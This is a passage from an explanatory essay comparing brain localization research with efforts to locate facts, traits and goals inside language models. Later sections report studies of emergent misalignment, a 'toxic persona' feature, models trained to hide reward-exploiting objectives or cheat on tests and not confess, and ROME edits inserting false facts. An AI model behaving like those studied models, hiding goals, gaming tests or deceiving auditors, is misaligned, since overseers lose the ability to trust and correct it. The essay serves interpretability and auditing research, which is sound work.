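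These experiments answer part of Lashley's question. A memory leaves a trace in particular cells, and reactivating a small group of them can be enough to bring back the fear. If the trace extends across dozens of regions, an animal can lose any one of them and still remember, which would explain why Lashley never found a single site. But this is not equipotentiality, because reactivating other cells in the same region did not bring back the fear in Liu's control group.

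The map does not prove that all 117 regions store something. A cell may be active during both learning and recall because it responds to the walls of the box, and the researchers manipulated cells in only some of the regions. It is also unclear whether the regions hold copies of the memory or different parts of it, such as the place and the fear. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug that prevents cells from making the proteins they need to strengthen their connections. The mice hardly froze when they returned to the box where they had received shocks, but they froze when light reactivated the marked cells. Strengthened connections may therefore be necessary for ordinary recall but only part of the trace. Lashley's rats had learned a maze habit rather than fear of a box, so they may have relied on other regions.

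### Knowledge neurons

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a model's feed-forward layers work like a lookup table. Each neuron has a key, which is the pattern in the text it responds to, and a value, which is a fixed list of numbers it adds to the model's activity when active. Adding the value makes certain tokens more likely. Damai Dai and colleagues went further in 2022 and claimed that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons".

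To find them, Dai's team gave every neuron the score

*α* = *w* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*γw*) d*γ*

Here *w* is the neuron's normal value, *P*(*x*) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value *x*, and *P*′ is the slope of *P*. The formula raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in tiny steps and adds up the changes in probability. When only one neuron varies, the total is *P*(*w*) − *P*(0), which is how much the probability would fall if a researcher set that neuron to zero, so the score is a kind of ablation result. The method keeps neurons that score highly across most wordings of the fact, and adjusts how many wordings it requires until two to five neurons are left. Because the search is adjusted to produce this small number, the number isn't evidence that the model stores a fact in only a few neurons.

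*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The plural neuron turned up for every tested pair of a plural word and a noun. Setting it to zero made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely too. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, though it occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron seems to reflect which words usually appear together rather than a rule of grammar.

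Silencing these neurons changed probabilities but flipped at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word. The method also failed in more than half of cases when applied to facts. In a 2023 evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Their experiments show that the search is not specific to facts, though they do not settle what should count as knowledge. The neurons it finds influence the answer, which usually depends more on the rest of the model.

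### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method called causal tracing, which requires three kinds of run. Take the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the clean run, the researcher records the model's activity at every token and layer, along with the probability of "Paris". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the lists of numbers for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, so that the model loses track of the subject. The last run has the same noise, but the researcher puts back the clean activity at one token and one layer, then lets the model finish normally. The effect of that piece of activity is

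effect = *P*(Paris, restored) − *P*(Paris, corrupted)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the run with restoration. The effect of restoration is 0.45, or 53 percent of the 0.85 that the noise removed. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer produces a map of where restoration helps most.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activity in the last layers at the end of the sentence recovered much of this, as expected so close to the output. Surprisingly, restoring activity in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Tower" in this example, also helped, recovering 8.7 points after layer 15. Restoring only the feed-forward layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6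 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This required restoring about ten neighbouring layers together, because a single layer adds too little to make a difference.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the Eiffel Tower when the model reaches "Tower", and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. The evidence supports causal localization in the sense that these layers are sufficient for recall, given the rest of the model. But this evidence comes from averages, and individual traces are less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used three wordings to trace where the same model recalls the Eiffel Tower's location. The effect peaked at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure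 in".

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If the middle layers store the fact, a researcher should be able to change it there. Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to do this. It treats *W*, the second grid of weights in a feed-forward layer, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key *k* is the list of neuron values at "Tower", averaged over several texts that end with "Eiffel Tower". The value *Wk* is what the layer adds to the model's activity.

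The researcher first searches for a new value *v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer adds it at "Tower". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The edit then replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* records which directions keys usually take in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly *v*. For any other key *q*, the layer's output moves by the same change multiplied by

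(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

A simplified example leaves out *C* and gives each key only two numbers. If the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0, 1), the Louvre's multiplier is 0 and the edit does not affect it. A landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) has a multiplier of 0.6, so it gets 60 percent of the push towards Rome. The division can also badly damage the model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to make a model place China in Antarctica, the denominator was about a thousand times outside its usual range. The weights changed enormously, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold.

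Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every edited sentence and in 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did nearly as well on paraphrases, but for similar subjects the true answer was more probable in only 40.4 percent of cases. ROME edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects on average. These results were good evidence that changing a small part of the weights can change a fact, and they seemed to show that causal tracing finds the right part.

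### Paraphrases and implied facts

Yao and colleagues also tested whether edits carry over to implied facts, for example by changing a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard and asking which city the person studied in. Editing methods succeeded on about 90 percent of simple paraphrases but only about 50 percent of questions about implied facts.

Niu and colleagues found that an edit can fail on sentences even closer to the edited one. They used ROME to make a model recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they edited the model to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada.

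The Canada example is weaker evidence than the dentist example. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. An unedited model may therefore store the two directions separately, as Meng and colleagues had acknowledged when they wrote that changing both would take two edits. An edit that changes only one direction can match how the model stores the fact. This explanation does not apply to the dentist example, because the unedited model gave the same answer to both wordings.

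An edited fact may also reach the output by an unusual route. Researchers can convert a model's activity into token scores after every layer to see when an answer emerges. Benz and colleagues did this for Elon Musk's birthplace. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared among the ten top-scoring tokens at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. This is one case, but it suggests that ROME can override a fact without replacing what the model had learned.

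### Tracing and editing disagree

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers can use tracing to choose which layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and used ROME to edit the fact at each of those layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

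At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. The tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6 percent.

The success of an edit depends less on the choice of layer than the figure of 94.7 percent suggests. ROME achieved an average of more than 96 percent of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from failures there. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with scores for paraphrases and for unrelated facts, with GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening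 facts. Tracing did best when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

The experiment separates the causal sense of localization from the editable one. Tracing shows where activity carries a fact during a run, but an edit at an earlier or later layer can override that activity. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues suggest more broadly that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to. A successful edit would then be weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Wang and Veitch reached the same conclusion when edits at random attention heads made a model truthful.

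### Planting information at a known site

Nobody knows in advance where a model has stored a fact, so researchers cannot easily check whether a method has found the right place. In 2024, Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues got around this by training only a small, chosen set of a model's weights on a new piece of text. Whatever the model learned had to be stored in those weights, so they could count how many of them each method found. In a second test, they silenced the neurons that a method had picked for a passage the model had memorised during its ordinary training, then checked whether the model forgot that passage but still remembered others.

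According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), methods borrowed from network pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a model, performed well. But silencing the neurons they found often damaged the model's memory of other passages too. The results with planted text show that a method can find information confined to a few weights, but not that ordinary training confines information this way. The damage to other passages suggests that it often does not.

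Studies of memorised text also disagree about which layers matter. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts work that emphasised the lower layers with work that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest ones. These findings are compatible if the lower layers identify the passage and the upper layers help write it out, since interfering with either step would stop the recitation.

### Grafting new facts

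Restoring the activity at "Tower" after layer 15 cannot show whether layer 15 retrieved the fact or only passed it on, because that activity contains everything earlier layers put there. Choosing a different layer does not fix this problem. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) therefore swapped weights instead of activity. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which films. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens, such as those of the first actor's name.

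Using the new weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered almost all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left performance near zero. In some models and sentences, one of the two was enough. The new weights at the last token could sometimes retrieve the second actor even when the original weights had processed the first actor's name, so the model can recall a fact at the last token instead of only copying it there through attention after recalling it earlier. Retrieval there depended on both attention and the feed-forward layers near the output.

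Grafting gives unusually direct causal evidence, because it shows which learned weights matter and when the model uses them. But it locates a fact only loosely, since a graft at one token can replace the weights in every layer. The test also counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely tokens. The facts were new to the model, so they may be stored differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in its original training.

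The best layers for adding new facts to a model depend on the editing method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B invented facts by training small additions to its weights, either in every layer or in a block of early, middle or late layers. Training every layer worked best, with 89.6 percent accuracy on direct and reworded questions. Among the blocks, the late layers worked best and the early ones poorly. ROME, by contrast, does best in earlier layers.

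### Experts in large models

Many recent models replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller blocks called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used this design to look for where facts are stored without adding noise. They asked two such models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. The models often answered correctly in some languages but not in others, so they looked for experts that were more active when the answer was right. For each question, they then switched off these experts, usually about 20 out of some 6,000. In more than 40 percent of over 400 cases, the model no longer answered correctly.

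Twenty experts are a small share of the model, but in the smaller of the two models they still contain roughly 90 million of its 30 billion weights. Bandarkar and colleagues did not search the first and last layers or the experts that were active for many questions, so they could not have found knowledge there. Their method works only for facts that a model knows unreliably, which may be the easiest to disrupt. Even so, more than half of the answers survived, which they take as a sign that the models store knowledge redundantly. The result supports causal localization for some fragile facts, in the sense that the model needs these experts to recall them.

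### Diffusion language models

All the models so far, apart from BERT, write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two comparable left-to-right models, to see whether both kinds store facts in the same place. In all four, restoring the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect. The peak effect was lower in the diffusion models, even for facts about which both kinds of model were equally confident. LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 percent as high as its counterpart's, which suggests that LLaDA spreads recall over more layers and tokens.

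Edits at this site worked well when the new answer was a single token, but in LLaDA the success rate fell from 92 to 27 percent when the answer was four tokens long. Park and Jo had searched for the new value only with every blank empty, whereas the model passes through partly filled states as it writes a long answer. When they added those states to the search and edited the same layers, success with four tokens rose to 73 percent. A failed edit at a site therefore does not show that the answer is stored elsewhere, because the edit itself may be poor.

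They then moved a window of four layers through each model and compared editing success with the strength of the trace. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the trace had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed almost perfectly with the trace in Dream, so unreliable tracing does not explain the difference.

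The result for LLaDA is compatible with Hase's, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, and used different facts for tracing and for editing. Suppose three facts trace to layers 4, 6 and 8, and all three are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average trace is centred on layer 6, the right place to edit, but two of the three facts trace to the wrong layer. An average can help researchers choose a default layer for a whole model. To claim that a particular fact is located where its trace peaks, they need to compare tracing and editing fact by fact, and in Hase's experiment the two did not match.

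## Where drives and goals are located

Claims about drives and goals are harder to test than claims about stored facts. Researchers can test for a fact with a question that has a known answer, but they have to infer a motive from behaviour, and several motives can lead to the same act. Neuroscientists have nevertheless made some of their boldest localization claims about motives, because electrical current applied to the right place in the brain can make an animal eat, flee or suddenly stop moving.

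### Reward sites

In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was sending quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in a rat's brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. In 1954 they reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed the lever repeatedly. In an early survey of 76 electrodes spread around the brain, rats worked for current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11.

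The experiment showed only that rats would work for the current, not that they enjoyed it. Writers nevertheless soon called the stimulated sites pleasure centres, a name that *On ‘modified human agents’*, a history of the period, still uses. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, an X-ray suggested that the first site was in or near the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, but nobody definitively verified where the electrode's tip was.

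In 1954 Eliot Stellar proposed that the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains separate centres for particular drives. *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior* lists hunger, satiety, sex and sleep among these drives and reports that the theory failed to explain later data, although parts of the hypothalamus do promote motivated behaviour in general.

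### One electrode for eating and drinking

At first, stimulation seemed to support Stellar's view. Electrical current in the lateral (outer) hypothalamus made well-fed rats eat, and the psychologist Neal Miller argued that it made them hungry. Chisholm's *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (1971) reviews evidence that the current did more than make their jaws move. During stimulation, rats that were full but mildly thirsty left a drinking tube and performed a response they had learned for getting food. Sweetening what they consumed increased their intake and making it bitter reduced it, as in ordinary hunger.

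Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski put food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge in the test chamber and noted whether electrical current to the hypothalamus made each rat eat, drink or gnaw. Then they removed the object the rat had chosen and kept stimulating the same site with the same current. *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968) reports that a rat that had very consistently done one thing, such as eating, could come to do another, such as drinking, just as consistently. If the current had made a rat hungry, the rat should have looked for more food when the pellets were removed.

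Chisholm suspected that the procedure had influenced which behaviour appeared first. When a rat showed no clear response, Valenstein's team stimulated it for 30 seconds every five minutes through the night, when rats normally eat and drink. The rat might have learned to connect the current with whatever it was already doing. But Valenstein and Cox found that food-deprived rats, which were eating during the stimulation, became drinkers as often as eaters. Chisholm also failed to influence the first behaviour by stimulating rats while they drank. Rats with more practice on the first object did, however, take longer to switch.

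Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970) concluded in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* that the hypothalamus has much less anatomical specificity than most researchers assumed. However, an electrode excites many kinds of cell and fibre near its tip, so it could fail to distinguish specialised cells that are mixed together.

Researchers can now stimulate one genetically defined type of cell in the hypothalamus, the AgRP neurons, which make mice eat when active. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that when these cells were stimulated before a mouse received a particular food, the mouse later overate that food but not others. In 2015 Marcelo Dietrich and colleagues came close to repeating Valenstein's experiment by activating AgRP neurons when no food was available. The mice foraged and performed repetitive actions,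 and stopped once they could eat. A hunger signal explains the foraging well but the repetitive actions less well. Hunger may therefore depend on a type of cell rather than on a spot that an electrode can isolate.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical that many of the reward sites release, produced pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls believing this too until his own experiments contradicted it. He measured pleasure by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one.

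Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped eating, but still showed normal signs of pleasure when given sugar. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that rats ate more than four times as much when their lateral hypothalamus was stimulated, but showed no more signs of pleasure and, if anything, more signs of disgust. Berridge calls the urge that dopamine supports "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". Evidence from people supports this distinction. Raising their dopamine with a drug does not increase the pleasure they report, and at least 15 percent of Parkinson's patients on certain newer dopamine drugs develop compulsions such as gambling, apparently without enjoying the activity more.

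Olds's rats may therefore have pressed the lever because the current made them want more of it, whether or not they liked it. Liking seems to be more localized than wanting. Berridge's group found "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the rat brain where certain drugs double or triple the signs of pleasure at a sweet taste. The same drugs do not increase these signs just outside the hotspots. But suppressing one hotspot while stimulating another prevents the increase, so no hotspot can produce it alone.

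The surroundings can also change what a site does. When Berridge's team injected a drug towards the front of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, rats ate much more. The same drug injected towards the back made them fearful, and normally tame rats might bite a hand that reached for them. At many sites in between, the drug was more likely to cause eating in a dark, quiet room and fear in a bright, noisy one. Only the sites at the two ends kept their effect in both rooms. A researcher who tested a middle site in only one room would have mislabelled it.

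Lesions also led researchers to mislabel regions. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus seemed to make rats find sugar disgusting, but *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus* explains that the cause was cell loss in a neighbouring region, the ventral pallidum.

### Delgado's bull

In 1963 José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale University, entered a bullring in Spain with a radio transmitter that controlled electrodes he had implanted in a fighting bull's brain. When the bull charged, he pressed a button, and the bull stopped and turned aside. The New York Times reported this on its front page two years later, and many people concluded that Delgado had switched off the animal's aggression.

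The current went to the caudate nucleus, one of the basal ganglia involved in movement. Valenstein later argued that it had simply forced the bull to turn. Delgado thought it had both forced the turn and reduced the bull's aggression. The bull's charge alone cannot show which of them was right, because a bull that has to turn will miss the man in front of it even if it still wants to gore him. A better test would have been to press the button while the bull stood quietly, to see whether it still turned, and again with a target beside it that it could attack while turning.

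### The amygdala and fear

There was much better evidence that the amygdala was the brain's fear centre. Joseph LeDoux and others had shown that rats need the amygdala to learn to freeze at a sound that predicts a shock. A woman known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to disease, showed no fear of snakes, spiders or a haunted house.

*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) reports that S.M. and two other people with such damage all panicked after a breath of 35 percent carbon dioxide. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) adds that they gasped, their hearts raced, they tried to tear off their masks, and they later said the sensations were completely new to them. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had expected them not to panic, because he had found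 that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide directly. The amygdala is therefore not necessary for fear or panic in general, though it may be necessary for fear of threats outside the body.

Feinstein's patients show that the old label covered too much, but LeDoux gave it up for a different reason. Berridge quotes him as writing that calling the rat circuit a fear system "was a mistake that has led to much confusion". LeDoux now reserves "fear" for a conscious feeling, which he thinks nobody can establish in a rat, and describes the circuit as detecting threats and triggering defences. Berridge replies that emotions can occur without conscious feelings, so a rat's reactions can count as evidence of fear. The two disagree about what to call the circuit's function.

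The label was also too narrow. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* reports that rats licked an empty bottle to earn stimulation of the amygdala's central nucleus. The stimulation generally made them consume more of the most valuable reward available.

### What a claim about a goal requires

A goal in a model is something inside it that guides its behaviour towards the same end across different situations. A claim about a goal is harder to test than one about a fact, because a goal should lead to different actions as the situation changes which actions serve it. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, by contrast, should lead to the answer "Paris" however a researcher words the question.

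Suppose that adding a direction to a shopping assistant's activity makes it recommend phones from a company called Acme. The direction might represent the goal of increasing Acme's sales, or it might only make the word "Acme" more likely. A researcher could test this by telling the assistant that Acme's phones are out of stock until Friday, since asking about more phones would not distinguish the two. An assistant with the goal should now suggest waiting, while one with only the verbal habit may still recommend an unavailable phone. If the researcher asks for a list of companies with dangerous batteries, an assistant with the goal should leave Acme out, and one with the habit should include it.

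This is Valenstein's test applied to a model. The researcher keeps the intervention the same, changes the situation, and checks whether the new behaviour serves the same end. Passing the test does not show that the goal is located at the site of the intervention, because random sites could pass too. Wang and Veitch similarly found that edits at random attention heads could make a model truthful. To support a claim about location, the researcher also has to make the usual comparison with other sites.

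A model can also have several goals and pursue one of them only in certain conditions, much as the middle sites in the nucleus accumbens had different effects in different rooms. A researcher who tests too few situations may mistake part of a goal for the whole, or miss it entirely.

### A maze with movable cheese

The clearest experiment on a goal inside a network used a much simpler system than a language model. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

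In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers measured the distances from the cheese to the corner and to the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. From these distances, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4 percent of the time. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

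About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 grids that were active where the cheese was, and replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence the route mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

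When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 values to a high number, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The same kind of edit could send it to different places, and the network produced the turns needed to get there. This is much better evidence of a goal than the behavior of Delgado's bull, which may have made the same turn whatever was in front of it.

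The edits only partly controlled the mouse. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location. The mouse was also harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner.

But a grid that tracks the cheese does not explain why the mouse goes to it. Editing the grids changes where the cheese appears to be but leaves the network's tendency to approach cheese as it was, just as moving a rat's food dish changes where the rat goes but not its hunger. Mini and colleagues located a representation of the goal's target, and their other results suggest that the network has more than one goal. They did not show which part of the network determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

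### Persona vectors

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for character traits. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering directions for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated procedure can produce a vector from just a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it weakens the trait. A later group made ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as extraversion, and found that adding vectors together combined the traits. Other researchers have tied refusal to one or a few directions.

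A trait is not necessarily a goal. If a flattery vector makes a model praise every poem, the model may have the goal of pleasing the user or only a habit of praising. The prompt "I hate compliments, so tell me what is wrong with this" distinguishes these explanations, because a model with the goal of pleasing the user should now criticise the poem.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. The results suggested that training had changed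 something general, such as the kind of character the model was playing.

Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a direction taken from one misaligned model could reduce misbehaviour in others trained on different data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after harmful training and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour without making the answers incoherent. The strongest usually responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned ones.

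The researchers chose these ten features because they worked for steering, so their success at it is not strong evidence of location. The same features also became active after training on bad advice in fields as different as medicine and car repair, which is more informative. References to playing a "bad boy" or a similar character also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that the team had rewarded for wrong answers, which fits the researchers' explanation.

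*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads in three harmful versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five heads that contributed most were the same in every version, and their activity was partly interchangeable. But all three versions began as the same model, so these heads might matter for many kinds of answer. Comparing the harmful versions with versions trained on harmless advice would help rule this out.

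### A persona that exists before the training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions in each of four subject areas, including code and sport. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random sets of four directions overlap by an average of

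4 / 5,120 ≈ 0.0008

on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. The persona directions from different subjects overlapped by 0.513. Directions for style, such as formal or casual writing, overlapped even more (0.801), so a large overlap does not by itself indicate a persona. But the persona directions shared across subjects were mostly distinct from the shared style directions, with an overlap of 0.182.

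Nadaf then removed this set of directions, called a subspace, from the model's activity throughout harmful training. If *h* is the activity and the columns of *U* are directions at right angles to one another that span the subspace, the activity becomes

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

Removing the persona subspace reduced the share of the trained model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona subspace to the untrained model's activity caused as many as 45.4 percent of its answers to be misaligned, while adding a random vector of equal strength had almost no effect.

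These comparisons are stronger evidence than successful steering alone. But removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the subspace may be necessary for learning that behaviour at all, rather than for spreading it to other subjects.

Editing the weights did not remove the misalignment. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight updates during training instead of from the activity, 26.6 percent of the answers were still misaligned. Three kinds of edit after training also left the tendency in place, and in one of them the harmful pattern re-formed almost entirely inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Broad misbehaviour in this model has therefore been localized in the causal sense, but nobody has localized it in a way that lets them edit it out.

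### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers invented the biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the model about them. The model also exploited biases that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. This is good behavioural evidence of a goal, because learned habits would not have covered the new cases.

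Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams identified the objective. The unsuccessful team could not examine the model's internal activity or its training data. The successful teams had access to both, so their success does not show that the objective had a particular location inside the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models to compare auditing methods. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached, and had been trained not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had another model write many opening passages for the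 audited model to continue, and did not examine the audited model's internals.

Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. With one of the easier models, which opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts, while two of the prompt-only tools succeeded in 15.

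The agent sometimes missed the answer even when it had a readable signal. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests, and one of its active features was for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this feature but asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better, so the results do not show how much information the features contain.

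All 56 models acquired their behaviours through brief, narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will also find those that arise naturally.

### The same intervention in a new situation

Mini and colleagues came closest to running Valenstein's test, because they could change the maze and check whether the mouse still reached the place they had chosen. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried part of it by testing their features on several kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause such errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. "Misalignment"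 therefore covers several tendencies that can occur separately, much as "reward" covered both wanting and liking.

AuditBench includes an unintended version of the test. One tool added a direction calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, in the hope that models would reveal their secrets. Instead, the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. An intervention that promoted honesty would not produce false confessions, so this direction may have promoted the kind of statement that honest models make when they have something to confess, even when it was untrue.

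The toxic persona feature could have a similar weakness. Steering with it produces answers that sound like a comically evil character, and a model could imitate a villain without pursuing a harmful goal. A stricter test would give the steered model a task in which it can do harm only by seeming helpful for the first hour. If the model announces its plans at once, the feature controls a role or a way of talking. If it waits, and chooses different steps when the obstacles change, there is much stronger evidence that the feature controls a goal.

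### Monitoring a trait

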